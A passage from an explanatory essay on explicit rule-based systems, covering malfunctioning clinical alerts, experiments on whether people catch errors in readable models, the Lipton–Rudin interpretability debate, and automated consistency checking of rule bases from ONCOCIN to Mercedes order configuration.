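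To estimate how many reminders were missing, Wright and his colleagues fitted a model to the daily counts from normal periods, allowing for weekends and the long-term trend. The model projected 33,293 reminders during the malfunction, but the system produced 23,519, a shortfall of 9,774. Fewer than 9,774 patients were affected, since the same reminder can fire several times for one person. The study does not establish whether any of them came to harm.

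The rule was a case of Lenat's "knowledge illusion". A physician who read it in English in 2012 would have found nothing wrong with it, because the medicine was still right and "amiodarone" still meant the same drug. But the program identified the drug by the number 40, which no longer covered new prescriptions.

### Three more faults at the same hospital

The discovery prompted the team to plot how often each of the hospital's 201 active alerts had fired. They investigated three more malfunctions.

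| Alert | What went wrong | How people noticed | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thyroid test for patients on amiodarone | The drug's code changed | By chance, in a demonstration | 9,774 alerts missing in over three years |
| Lead test for two-year-olds | Someone added two stray conditions to the rule | The firing chart | 176,708 alerts missing in 850 days |
| Reminders throughout the system | A software upgrade changed how the system processed them | Users complained at once | 859,182 extra alerts in a few days |
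| Antiplatelet drugs for coronary artery disease | An outside drug classification service failed | Users complained almost at once | 69,592 extra alerts in 19 days |

In the last two cases the rules were correct as written. The upgrade included a small cleanup of the reminder code, which the programmers did not expect to change anything. Afterwards, the chart of a healthy two-month-old boy showed reminders for mammograms and Pap smears. The antiplatelet rule recommended drugs such as aspirin for heart patients who were not taking one. Its builders had it look up the drug class in an outside service, which was easier to maintain than a list of every drug. After a server restarted, that service began returning an empty list for the class, so the alert fired even for patients who were already taking aspirin.

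The lead rule was different because someone had changed the rule itself, adding conditions for the child's sex and smoking status but leaving their values blank. The system treated blank conditions as false, so the rule could never fire. Wright and colleagues suspect that an engineer had meant to edit another rule. Nobody had a reason to open the lead rule, though anyone who did would probably have wondered why a rule for two-year-olds mentioned smoking.

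Clinicians complained about extra alerts within days, while the two faults that suppressed alerts lasted for years. People rarely notice a missing reminder, especially if they were relying on it to remember the test.

### How common such faults are

Wright and colleagues also sent a survey to a mailing list for chief medical information officers, who oversee clinical computing in their organizations. Of the 29 who replied, 27 had experienced at least one malfunction, and 19 had them at least once a year. Eighteen blamed upgrades of the record software, and 18 blamed changes to codes or data fields. None was totally confident of catching every malfunction before it reached users. The sample was small and not representative, and people who had seen a malfunction may have been more likely to answer.

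A larger collection of cases followed. Wright, Ai and colleagues (2018), in *Clinical decision support alert malfunctions*, analyzed 68 malfunctions from 14 American sites, most of which used commercial record systems. Their causes fall roughly into three groups:

- **Mistakes in designing or building the rule (25 cases).** For example, an analyst entered the wrong lower age limit for a chlamydia screening reminder.
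- **Changes or faults in the rule's surroundings (37 cases).** These included new codes, changed units, defects in the record software, errors in moving rules from a test system to the live one, and failures of outside services.
- **Other causes (6 cases).** In three of these, the text of the alert did not match the rule's logic.

Reading the rules might have caught many of the mistakes in the first group, but it would have helped much less with the second. One hospital had a rule that recommended blood tests for patients taking carbamazepine, an epilepsy drug. When a new brand, Equetro, came out, the hospital added it to the drug dictionary but not to the rule, so physicians got no reminders for patients who took it.

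Changes outside the hospital can also stop an alert from working. In 2021 American regulators approved a nasal spray for dry eyes that contained varenicline, previously sold only as a pill for quitting smoking. One healthcare organization had an alert that suggested treatment for smokers who were not already receiving any. The spray was automatically added to the alert's list of smoking treatments, so the alert stopped firing for smokers who used the spray for their eyes. Wright, Nelson and colleagues (2022), in *Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes*, report that one of them discovered this after seeing a Facebook advertisement for the spray. At several other organizations, eye drops for glaucoma had similarly suppressed alerts about heart drugs.

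More recent studies have found the same kinds of faults. *Applying an Empirical Taxonomy to Alert Malfunctions in a Pragmatic Trial* (2025) describes eight malfunctions in a single alert for patients with kidney disease and high blood pressure, which researchers were monitoring closely as part of a randomized trial. Mistakes in design and construction were the most common causes, so changes in an alert's surroundings do not explain every malfunction. *A Two-Phase Framework Leveraging User Feedback and Systemic Validation* (2025) followed a commercial system in 14 Canadian hospitals and other acute care facilities for two years. It reports a malfunction rate that was generally below 2% but rose when the facilities installed or upgraded their record systems. A low rate is compatible with the survey, because a hospital with hundreds of rules can expect a few to fail even if nearly all of them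 work.

### Watching how often alerts fire

A chart of how often an alert fires can reveal a fault even when nobody knows the cause. In one of the 68 cases, a hospital stopped receiving results from an outside service that judged whether scans were appropriate. No alerts appeared for four days, and nobody complained. Automated monitoring caught the problem because the alert had dropped from over 1,000 firings a day to none.

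*Clinical decisions support malfunctions in a commercial electronic health record* (Kassakian, Yackel and colleagues, 2017) describes a trial of the method at Oregon Health and Science University. One of the researchers looked through five years of firing history for 226 alert rules and picked out 21 with suspicious patterns. Eight had innocent explanations, four were malfunctions and nine remained unexplained. Neither users nor the hospital's analysts had identified any of the four malfunctions.

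One of these rules was meant to steer physicians who ordered enoxaparin, a blood thinner, to a standard set of orders. Its builders had put a dummy entry for the drug in the list that physicians searched, and the rule fired when someone chose it. In 2015, routine maintenance added the real drug to the list, physicians chose that instead, and the alert almost stopped firing. Another rule checked that cancer patients had a recent height measurement, which clinicians need to calculate many chemotherapy doses. It stopped working when the clinic it was tied to ceased to be a department in the record system. Such departments exist mainly for billing and scheduling, and they can change without any visible change in the clinic.

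A third rule reminded staff to give patients a flu vaccine before they went home. Analysts switched it off after each flu season and had to remember to switch it on again. In two seasons nobody switched it back on, because the person responsible was on leave.

Kassakian and colleagues also tested whether a computer could find the suspicious patterns. They used control charts, which flag a count that strays too far from its average or stays on one side of it for too long. The charts were usable for 154 of the 226 rules. The charts flagged 18 of the 19 suspicious patterns they could check, but also 44 rules that had looked normal to the human reviewer. These numbers measure agreement with the reviewer, not success at finding real faults. They suggest that automatic monitoring would miss little that a person would see, but that staff would spend much of their time on false alarms.

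Monitoring firing rates can also miss malfunctions. Of the 68 malfunctions in the 2018 collection, 37 had been present since the rule went live, so there was no earlier period of normal firing to compare with. Even when a rule worked at first, a slow decline in firing, like that of the amiodarone reminder, is easy to overlook.

*A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues, 2025) describes a screening of about 1,500 alerts that interrupt clinicians' work at the Mayo Clinic. One alert, which warned that a patient's isolation precautions did not match their infection, began firing much more often in April 2023, around the time Mayo ended universal masking for COVID-19. Technical reviewers found no error in its logic and no relevant change to the live system. Interviews pointed to the new masking policy, high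 staff turnover, and nurses who thought the alert was outside their job. The timing makes the policy a plausible cause, though its effect is hard to separate from the other factors.

Al Wahsh and colleagues count any undesired output as a malfunction, even if the rule worked as designed. They also started from the alerts that staff overrode most often, so their method is better suited to finding alerts that annoy people than alerts that have stopped firing.

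Hospitals can deal with annoying alerts quickly. *Leveraging 10 Days of Alert Malfunction*, published in February 2026, describes a new alert that fired 1,866 times in five days. Clinicians dismissed it 91% of the time, and the organization removed it within ten days. The several committees that helped develop the alert had not prevented the problem, but the complaints made it impossible to overlook.

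### How quickly staff could find and repair a fault

Explicit rules made some repairs easy because staff could correct a single line, which they could not have done in a neural network that had learned to give the same reminders. Once Wright suspected that the amiodarone reminder was faulty, staff could compare the drug's code in the rule with its code in the drug dictionary. At another site, a rule recommended checking drug levels in patients who took cyclosporine, which is necessary when the drug protects a transplanted organ but not when it treats dry eyes. Physicians overrode the alert with comments such as "cyclosporine is eye drops!", and staff fixed the rule by restricting it to forms of the drug that act on the whole body.

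Repairs took longer when the cause was outside the rule. Users reported the antiplatelet alert almost immediately, but it took several teams weeks to trace the fault to the drug classification service. XCON's maintainers knew that Digital was releasing new products and that the rules would have to change, but the people in charge of a hospital's rules may not hear about a new drug code or a restarted server.

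Staff also had trouble finding earlier versions of a rule. Engineers at Brigham and Women's were supposed to record every edit by hand, but their log showed no change to the lead rule since 2006. The investigators found an automatic log by reading the system's source code, but a software fault made it impossible to reconstruct the order of the changes. They then retrieved old backup tapes and compared the rule before and during the malfunction, which made the two stray conditions easy to see.

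The Oregon group could not explain nine of its patterns. They searched work logs and questioned analysts, pharmacists and clinicians, but the record system overwrote the old version of a rule whenever someone edited it. To investigate further, they would have had to map every attribute that defined each rule, which they judged too expensive.

Their fourth confirmed malfunction began in October 2010, when someone edited a reminder to give antiplatelet drugs to patients with coronary artery disease. The edit added anticoagulants to the drugs that would suppress the reminder, so it should have fired less often, but it began firing at least twice as often the same day. The logic was short and inspectable, yet the pharmacy specialists involved in the change, who knew it best, could not explain its behavior in the live system.

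### Whether working alerts improve care

A missing alert matters only if it would have helped. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (January 2026) cites research linking decision support to reductions of up to 81% in hospital medication errors, but it also notes that clinicians sometimes override more than 90% of alerts. *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* (October 2026) cites an override rate as high as 96%.

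Overriding an alert can be reasonable. In *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert*, a 2025 study of a blood pressure alert for kidney patients, physicians overrode more than half of the alerts. They most often said they would first repeat the measurement, review the chart or talk to the patient, all of which can be good reasons to wait.

Narrow alerts about a definite error can change what clinicians do. *System-Wide, Electronic Health Record–Based Medication Alerts for Appropriate Prescribing*, a pilot trial in 2022 and 2023, tested warnings about unsuitable prescriptions for two blood thinners. Most of these prescriptions were for doses that were too low. Clinicians changed the prescription in 83 of 243 encounters, or 34%. Both groups received the alerts and differed only in whether physicians could refer the case to a pharmacist. The trial therefore had no comparison group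 without alerts, and some clinicians might have noticed the error by themselves.

There is evidence that physicians often miss the thyroid test that the Boston reminder was meant to prompt for patients on amiodarone. *Thyroid Monitoring and Amiodarone-Induced Thyroid Disease in Australian General Practice* (2026) followed 1,306 patients who began long-term treatment and found that 17.3% had no thyroid test on record over 18 months. Among those with at least one test, more than a quarter developed an underactive or overactive thyroid. The rate may be lower among untested patients, since physicians probably test more when they suspect a problem, but nobody knows which of them need treatment without a test.

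## Experiments on whether people find errors in models they can read

In a 1980 survey, the MYCIN group asked 146 physicians to rate 15 possible requirements for a medical advice program on a scale from -2 (unimportant) to 2 (important). *An Analysis of Physicians’ Attitudes* (Teach and Shortliffe, 1981) reports that the ability to explain advice ranked first, with an average of 1.42, while common sense averaged 0.75. The physicians did not think a program had to be perfect. They gave average ratings of -0.25 to never making an error in planning treatment and -0.45 to never making a wrong diagnosis.

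Teach and Shortliffe concluded from a survey that physicians would reject a program that gave dogmatic advice, even if it was very accurate. More than half of the physicians surveyed had signed up for a course on medical computing, so others may have felt differently. But the survey measured what physicians would accept, and nobody had tested whether explanations help people catch mistakes. Teach and Shortliffe recommended that explanations be "understandable and persuasive", but a persuasive explanation of bad advice makes the mistake harder to catch. MYCIN's explanations displayed its rules, and would have displayed an incorrect rule just as clearly.

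### Pricing apartments with a readable model

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018, final version 2021), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues ran four experiments to test whether people find errors in models they can read. They recruited 3,800 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small tasks, and asked them to estimate apartment prices in one New York neighborhood with a model's help.

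The model was a linear formula, which multiplies each input by a fixed weight and adds up the results. Like a rule base, it had parts that a person could read one at a time, though it contained no if-then rules. One weight added $350,000 for each bathroom, and another added $1,000 for each square foot.

Some participants used a version of the model with two inputs, bathrooms and square footage, and others used a version with eight. The clear versions showed the model's weights, while the opaque versions showed only the predicted price. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment, and all versions predicted the same price for every apartment but one. Differences in behavior therefore had to come from how the researchers presented the model.

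In the first experiment, participants practiced on ten apartments and then priced 12 more. For each, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then estimated the price themselves. The last two apartments were unusual. One was a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms, and the other was invented by the researchers and had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model priced the invented apartment $700,000 above an otherwise identical one with one bathroom, because it did not account for how many bathrooms a one-bedroom apartment can use.

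People with the clear two-input version guessed the model's predictions best, as the researchers had expected, while those with the clear eight-input version guessed worst. Showing more of a model therefore did not always make it easier to understand. On ordinary apartments, people followed the clear two-input version no more closely than the opaque eight-input one. Their own price estimates would have been more accurate, on average, if they had copied the model's.

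On the three-bathroom apartment, people who could see the model's weights stayed closer to its inflated price than people who could not. On the two-bathroom apartment, seeing the weights did not significantly change how far people departed from the model, but those who saw them made worse estimates of the real price. People who had no model did better on this apartment than people who had one.

The later experiments changed the procedure to find out why.

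| Experiment | People | Main change | Effect of showing the weights on the three-bathroom apartment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | None | People corrected the model less |
| 2 | 750 | Prices were a tenth as high, closer to those in the rest of the country | People corrected the model less |
| 3 | 1,000 | People estimated every price before they saw the model | No significant difference |
| 4, without warning | 397 | People did not guess the model's prediction | People corrected the model less |
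| 4, with warning | 403 | A message in red pointed out the unusual number of rooms | No significant difference |

### Why the weights made mistakes harder to catch

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest two causes. The first is information overload, since someone busy with a display of weights may not notice that a one-bedroom apartment has three bathrooms. The second is anchoring, the tendency of estimates to drift toward a number the person has just seen. People with the clear two-input version could work out the model's inflated price, and their guess at it was still on the screen when they gave their own estimate. People with an opaque version apparently assumed that the model would allow for the odd layout, so the guess on their screen was lower.

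Experiment 3 fits both explanations, because people had already looked at each apartment without the model and saw their own earlier guess on the screen. When Experiment 4 removed the guess, showing the weights did harm again, so anchoring on the guess cannot fully explain the harm. The warning then eliminated the difference, as one would expect if people had overlooked the layout.

This is good evidence for information overload, but the researchers did not measure what people looked at. People may also have taken the weights as a justification for the model's price. Someone who reads that a bathroom adds $350,000 might take this as a fact about New York and conclude that three bathrooms really are worth that much. A warning about the layout could have weakened that belief too. The researchers also inferred from the price estimates whether people had noticed a mistake, so a participant who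 noticed it but didn't know how much to subtract would have looked much like one who had missed it.

The researchers themselves had read the model and seen that it would overvalue extra bathrooms. They invented an apartment to expose this weakness, which they say would have been harder with an opaque model. Seeing the weights helped people who were looking for a fault in the model but hindered people who were using it to price apartments. Clancey was also studying MYCIN's rules, not using them to treat patients, when he found how much they left out.

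Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues recommend asking people for their own judgment before they see the model's. They also recommend hiding the model's workings until someone asks for them, which MYCIN already did.

### Working out what rules will do

Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, studied sets of if-then rules for choosing meals or medicines for imaginary aliens, a setting in which participants could not rely on what they already knew. One rule, paraphrased, was to recommend either spices or a combination of vegetables and grains if the alien was calm, or if it was nodding and the weather was sunny. Participants had to work out a recommendation, check whether a given recommendation fitted the rules, or decide whether changing one fact would change the answer. The researchers recruited 900 people but analysed data from only 367,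 mostly because the others had failed the practice questions.

Lengthening the rule sets from two lines to as many as ten added roughly 10 seconds to the time people needed to answer correctly. Increasing the number of newly defined concepts from one to five added roughly 20 seconds. People were also slower when a concept had its own name and definition than when each rule spelled it out in full. GARVAN-ES1's thyroid rules relied heavily on named shorthand, which probably slowed down outsiders reading them, though someone who used the names every day would get used to them.

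None of these changes had a significant effect on accuracy. Lage and colleagues had told participants to put accuracy before speed, and they think this is why the added difficulty made people slower rather than less accurate. Ten lines also fit on one screen, so the result is weak evidence about a system the size of XCON. People did make more mistakes when they had to say what would happen if a fact changed than when they only had to apply the rules. Maintainers face a harder version of that task whenever they edit a rule and try to predict the effects.

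*Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (Slack, Friedler and colleagues, 2019) compared decision trees, logistic regression and very small neural networks with three units in the middle layer. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions in which each answer determines the next question. Logistic regression turns a weighted sum into a probability. The 930 people in the analysis worked through each kind of model by hand, then predicted how its output would come out after a small change to the input. Guessing would have been right half the time.

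| Model | Correct on the original input | Correct after a small change |
|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 717 (77%) | 719 (77%) |
| Logistic regression | 592 (64%) | 579 (62%) |
| Small neural network | 556 (60%) | 499 (54%) |

People were clearly more accurate with decision trees, but their accuracy fell as the number of steps through the tree increased. After a small change to the input, their answers for the neural network were no better than chance.

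A newer experiment suggests that the advantage of decision trees depends on the task. In *Rules or Weights*, Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) asked 340 people to predict how a neural network would classify wines or mushrooms. They showed participants a simplified version of the network as a set of weights, a decision tree, or both. The weights helped more with wine, and the tree helped more with mushrooms, whose features combined in less regular ways. People also did significantly worse when they had to remember the tree than when they could look at it, which matters because most people who have read a system's rules will later work from memory. As in the alien experiments, questions about changing the outcome were harder than questions about predicting it.

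Research of this kind still concentrates on whether people can predict a model's output and whether they trust it. In *ReShap* (2026), 50 people tried to predict which move a decision tree would choose in the video game Ms. Pac-Man, then rated how much they trusted it. Such experiments test whether people understand readable models, but not whether they find errors in them, because someone can apply a rule perfectly even when the rule is wrong. In the alien experiments, participants had no way to know that a rule was wrong.

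### Planted errors in written reasoning

Language models often write out their reasoning in ordinary sentences before they answer. People can read this reasoning trace, but unlike MYCIN's traces, it may not match the computation that produced the answer. In *Critical or Compliant*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) tested whether people notice mistakes in these traces.

The researchers showed each of 800 people a picture, a short description of a situation, and a reasoning trace that ended with a judgment that someone's behavior was acceptable or unacceptable. They had left some traces intact and altered others by removing an important step, inserting a contradiction, or adding an invented detail. They asked each person whether the reasoning contained an error, how much they agreed with the judgment, and whether they would trust the system to make similar judgments.

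| Trace | People who reported an error | Average agreement (1–7) | Average trust (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 15.5% | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 3.52 | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 3.38 | 2.22 |

Most people caught the contradictions and invented details, but missing steps were much harder to catch. About 16% of people reported errors in intact traces. Removing a step raised that rate by only 24 percentage points, compared with 54 for a contradiction. This matches the experience with MYCIN and cholera. Park and colleagues also found that omissions were the most common fault in unaltered AI-generated traces. AI models doing the same checking task also missed omissions more often than other errors, so adding an automatic checker may not solve the problem.

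Confident wording, such as "it is evident that", made people less likely to report an error, but it did not make them trust the system more. People who agreed with a judgment tended to trust the system and to report fewer errors. Park and colleagues take this as a sign that people judge reasoning by its conclusion. That is plausible, but some of the pattern is reasonable, since a person who spots a contradiction has good reason to trust the system less.

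Like the apartment studies, the experiment found that people often miss mistakes in material they can read, but its results for blatant mistakes are more encouraging. This may be partly because the researchers asked people directly whether there was an error, while the apartment buyers only had to name a price. Park and colleagues point out that moral judgments are an especially hard test because readers have no agreed answer to check them against.

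### Lipton's doubts and Rudin's case for readable models

Nearly all of these experiments used models small enough to fit on a screen. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, argues that size can matter more than format. Lipton calls a model *simulatable* if a person can work through every calculation in a reasonable time, and *decomposable* if each part has an intuitive meaning. A large rule base can be decomposable without being simulatable. Because people have limited patience and memory, Lipton concludes that an unwieldy list of rules or a deep decision tree may be less transparent than a compact neural network.

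Lipton also notes that a decision tree can be huge even when the path for any one case is short. A person may then follow every step of one decision and still have little idea what the tree will do with the next case. MYCIN's users had the same problem when they typed WHY to see the program's reasoning.

Slack and colleagues found that accuracy fell as trees required more steps, which supports part of the argument. But they did not test a very large tree against a small network, and their networks were hard to follow even with three units in the middle layer. Lipton's comparison is therefore plausible but untested. A compact network also tends to have parts with no obvious meaning, so a specialist could not check them one by one against a textbook.

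Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues for using models that people can read when making decisions about bail or medical treatment. Many researchers instead keep an opaque model and build a second, simpler model to explain it. Rudin objects that the explanation cannot match the original everywhere, because if it did, people could use it instead of the original. If the explanation is wrong in a tenth of cases, users cannot know which ones.

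The usual reply is that readable models are less accurate. Rudin calls this a myth, at least for data in tables with meaningful columns, and her best-known example is COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. It uses more than 130 factors, and its formula is secret. An algorithm called CORELS, which searches for the best short list of rules, produced this alternative from data on Broward County, Florida:

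1. If the person is a man aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
2. Otherwise, if the person is 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offenses, predict an arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offenses, predict an arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

The list's rates of correct and incorrect predictions were similar to those of COMPAS. It is also much easier to use correctly. Rudin points out that if clerks mistype 1% of entries, more than half of all COMPAS questionnaires will contain an error.

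In a 2018 competition to explain credit decisions, readable models performed as well as opaque ones. Rudin also worked on predicting electrical failures in New York City, where the performance of different algorithms on the same data varied by at most 1%. Her team could interpret the results, which helped them find errors in the data and false assumptions about it. Fixing these improved the predictions significantly.

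Rudin offers a general reason to expect such results. A limited dataset usually fits many different models about equally well. If this set of good models is large and varied, it probably includes a simple one, though finding it may take a lot of computation. She presents this as a theory, and whether it holds depends on the data. Matching COMPAS does not show that either model is accurate enough to decide whether someone goes to jail. The argument also gives little reason to expect that a short rule list could do the open-ended work of a language model.

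Lipton and Rudin disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. The CORELS list has three rules and a default, and Rudin complains about algorithms that use 200 conditions where five would do. By that standard, XCON was not readable either. A very short list also makes some omissions easy to see, such as the CORELS list's omission of how serious the current crime is. COMPAS also leaves this out, and Rudin suspects that many judges do not know that.

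Rudin's accuracy figures help show whether a readable model can be reliable, but they don't measure whether its users will catch its errors. The apartment experiments give reason to doubt that users will. They don't support using opaque models instead, since people priced ordinary apartments about as well with the clear two-input model as with the opaque ones, and its output was the easiest to predict.

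### Specialists and long audits

The people in these experiments were mostly lay volunteers who had not seen the model before and spent less than an hour with it. Even studies that test error finding directly tend to use short tasks. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (2025), 125 undergraduates each checked ten explanations of grade-school math problems. By contrast, a pathologist who maintains a rule base for years knows the subject, sees the consequences of mistakes and has time to learn how the system behaves.

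Expertise does not prevent people from deferring to a machine. *Augmentation or erosion*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced readers and from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced ones. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (2026), physicians struggled to learn from evidence that contradicted an AI system's suggestions. Neither experiment gave the physicians a readable model, which might have helped them. However, *MDEF-AI* (2026) cites systematic reviews in which explanations did not consistently improve clinicians' decisions.

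The best evidence that specialists can find errors by reading a model comes from projects such as Rudin's work on the New York grid and Clancey's study of MYCIN. In both, people who understood the system spent a long time looking for its errors. Neither project had a comparison group working with an opaque model, and people are more likely to write up an audit that found errors. A better test would add wrong rules to a working rule base, remove some correct ones, and have specialists work with the system for several months, letting only half of them read the rules. There seems to be no published experiment of this kind.

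## Rules checked by machine, from cancer treatment to car orders and proofs

The volunteers in those experiments often missed errors in models that fitted on one screen, and most working rule bases are far larger. The best argument for explicit rules may therefore be that programs can read them too. Because each rule is precise and in a fixed format, a program can compare it with all the others and find contradictions and gaps, even when the rule base is too large for anyone to read in full.

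### ONCOCIN's dose tables

ONCOCIN, the Stanford group's system for chemotherapy, advised on patients in experimental treatment programs. A written protocol for each program set out the drugs, the schedule of tests and the circumstances in which physicians should lower a dose. Suwa, Scott and Shortliffe (1982), in *An Approach to Verifying Completeness and Consistency in a Rule-Based Expert System*, describe a program that checked ONCOCIN's rules while the group was still writing them. It looked for four kinds of problem:

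- *Conflict:* two rules apply in the same situation but give different results.
- *Redundancy:* two rules apply in the same situation and give the same result.
- *Subsumption:* two rules give the same result, but one has extra conditions, so the other applies whenever it does.
- *Missing rule:* a situation calls for a decision, and no rule makes one.

ONCOCIN was easier to check than MYCIN because it had no certainty factors. Every condition was either true or false, and once a rule had set a value, the program tried no other rules for it. The checker grouped the rules that set the same value for the same drug and treatment. It then listed every combination of the conditions in each group and worked out which rules applied to each combination.

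One group of seven rules set the dose of cytoxan, a cancer drug, in a drug combination called CVP. Someone had just added one rule and deleted another, and wanted to know whether this had caused errors. The dose depended on three yes-or-no facts, so there were eight possible cases.

| Blood counts high enough? | First chemotherapy cycle? | First cycle since major radiation? | Rules and doses | Problem reported |
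|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 80: 250 mg/m² | None |
| No | Yes | Yes | 667 and 67: 250 mg/m², reduced for low counts | Redundancy |
| Yes | Yes | No | 76: previous dose plus 50 mg/m² | None |
| No | Yes | No | None | Missing rule |
| Yes | No | Yes | 82: 250 mg/m² or the previous dose, whichever is lower | None |
| No | No | Yes | 600: same as rule 82; 69: same, but reduced for low counts | Conflict |
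| Yes | No | No | 76: previous dose plus 50 mg/m² | None |
| No | No | No | None | Missing rule |

Rule 76 did not conflict with rules 80 and 82 because it was a default, which ONCOCIN used only when no ordinary rule applied. A physician reading rule 600 might have noticed that it left out the reduction for low blood counts. The missing rules would have been harder to spot, and at least one was probably more important. The last row describes an ordinary patient who is partway through treatment, has had no recent radiation and has low blood counts. The deletion could explain both gaps if the deleted rule had covered everyone with low counts and no recent radiation.

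Suwa, Scott and Shortliffe report in *Completeness and Consistency in a Rule-Based System*, a later version of the article, that the checker found rules the cancer specialist had overlooked. It also found conflicts and redundancies, usually because someone had assigned a rule to the wrong drug or treatment. The paper does not give the number of errors. The checker also helped people understand the rule base, since specialists and engineers both found its tables much easier to interpret than a list of rules.

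A specialist still had to judge the results. The checker treated every combination as needing a rule, even impossible ones such as a pregnant man or an alcoholic infant. Redundant rules did no harm in ONCOCIN until someone changed one and forgot the other, but with such rules MYCIN would have counted the same evidence twice. Even false alarms could be useful, as when discussing a proposed rule for a meaningless combination revealed that several yes-or-no facts would make more sense as different values of a single variable.

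The checker could also miss a potentially serious problem. Another of its tables covered two rules that lowered the dose of the drug DTIC for patients with few white blood cells. A count of at least 1,500 but below 2,000 reduced the dose to 25%, and the next band up reduced it to 50%. The default was 100%. Suwa and colleagues report that the checker found no problems in this table. But neither rule covered counts below 1,500, so by default the patients with the fewest white cells would have received the full dose. Presumably another part of ONCOCIN delayed their treatment. The checker did not confirm this, because it tested for conflicting or missing rules, not for whether a lower count could lead to a higher dose.

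*Checking an Expert Systems Knowledge Base for Consistency and Completeness* (1985) describes a similar program, CHECK, for a system used at Lockheed. CHECK added tests for rules that led back to themselves and for conditions that nothing could establish.

### Why this was not enough for MYCIN

MYCIN's builders had found that analyzing the rules was no substitute for running cases. One reason is that MYCIN's rules recorded very different kinds of knowledge in the same format. *Major Lessons from This Work* gives examples:

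- a definition: all *E. coli* are gram-negative rods
- a cause: streptomycin can cause deafness
- a rule of thumb from experience: drugs taken by mouth are less reliable in children than injections
- a coincidence: at one hospital, *E. coli* has infected proportionally more left-handed people than right-handed ones

A checker could detect that a rule about left-handed patients contradicted another rule, but not that the rule was based on a coincidence. ONCOCIN suited this kind of checking better than MYCIN because its rules mostly restated written protocols, while MYCIN's were rules of thumb with no such document to check them against. A rule that matched the protocol was correct for ONCOCIN's purposes, whether or not the protocol was the best treatment.

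### PROSE and declarative product knowledge

In configuration, too, much of the knowledge comes from documents. AT&T's engineering drawings set out what customers could order, but staff had copied the information into paper guides, spreadsheets and small programs, which often went out of date. PROSE, which AT&T first released in August 1990, put this knowledge in one place. Wright, Weixelbaum and colleagues (1993) explain in *A Knowledge-Based Configurator that Supports Sales, Engineering, and Manufacturing* that they wanted to avoid the maintenance burden of XCON's production rules, because some of AT&T's products changed almost as fast as Digital's.

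PROSE's knowledge was declarative, meaning it described valid products without giving the steps for configuring them. For example, two types of circuit pack shared the seven slots on one kind of shelf for telephone equipment. PROSE stored a statement that the number of packs of the first type could be at most seven minus the number of the second. If an engineer chose two packs of the second type, the program calculated that at most five of the first would fit. It could use the same statement to design a new order or to check one that a customer had put together by hand.

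C-Classic, the underlying language, compared the descriptions when someone loaded the knowledge base and rejected inconsistent ones. AT&T's developers likened this to a compiler that catches errors before a program runs, and said it gave them confidence to make frequent changes. After a major redesign of one product, they updated only the knowledge base, and the programs for pricing, engineering and customer service could all use the change at once.

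To keep the checking fast, C-Classic's designers had left out general ways of expressing "or" and "not". The developers managed without them but had to write some tests in the ordinary programming language C, and C-Classic presumably could not check the logic inside those tests. The developers give no count of the errors C-Classic caught, so the evidence for its value is mainly their own experience.

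### Every possible Mercedes

DaimlerChrysler had a harder version of the same problem. *Practical Applications of SAT* (Sinz, 2005) reports 692 options and 952 restrictions for the Mercedes C-class alone. The company typically built more than 30,000 of these cars before two orders were identical. If a rule was wrong, the company could turn away a customer whose car it could have built, or accept an order for an impossible car and perhaps have to stop the assembly line.

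The company's mainframe system, Dialog, processed each order in three steps. The examples come mostly from Sinz (2002), in *Formal Verification in an Industrial Context*:

1. It added any options the order implied. A car going to Belgium or Guatemala got equipment for a fire extinguisher.
2. It checked the restrictions. A police car had to have a high-capacity battery, for instance.
3. It selected the parts. An armored car got a special seal on the driver's door.

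ONCOCIN's method would not have worked on Dialog's rules, because every extra yes-or-no condition doubles the size of the table, and 692 options give more than 10²⁰⁸ combinations. Around 2000, researchers at the University of Tübingen built a program called BIS that could check the rules without listing the combinations or running any orders. *Formal methods for the validation of automotive product configuration data* (Sinz, Kaiser and Küchlin, 2003) gives the fullest account of BIS.

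BIS treats each option as a variable that is true if the order includes that option and false otherwise. It joins all the rules into one long formula that is true for exactly the orders the rules allow. Questions about orders then become questions about whether a formula is *satisfiable*, meaning that some choice of true and false for its variables makes the formula true.

Here is a small example with one real rule and two invented ones:

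- A police car (P) must have the high-capacity battery (B).
- The high-capacity battery requires an automatic gearbox (A).
- Police cars come only with a manual gearbox.

To find out whether anyone can order a police car, BIS would add P to the rules and test this formula:

> (if P then B) and (if B then A) and (if P then not A) and P

If P is true, the first rule makes B true and the second makes A true, but the third makes A false. No choice of values works, so nobody can order a police car. Each rule looks reasonable by itself, and different departments might have written them. The solver, the part of BIS that tests formulas, reached this kind of answer by working out which values the rules forced. When nothing more was forced, it picked an option and tried it as true and as false.

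The same method answers several other questions. In the table, R stands for all of the rules on valid orders joined together.

| Question | Formula to test | Result that suggests an error |
|---|---|---|
| Can any valid order include option x? | R and x | Unsatisfiable |
| Can any valid order leave out option x? | R and not x | Unsatisfiable, if x is meant to be optional |
| Does any valid order need part p? | R and the condition for selecting p | Unsatisfiable |
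| Can one car get two alternative parts for the same place? | R and the conditions for selecting both | Satisfiable |

A test like the third would have found the four rules in the thyroid listing that could never fire.

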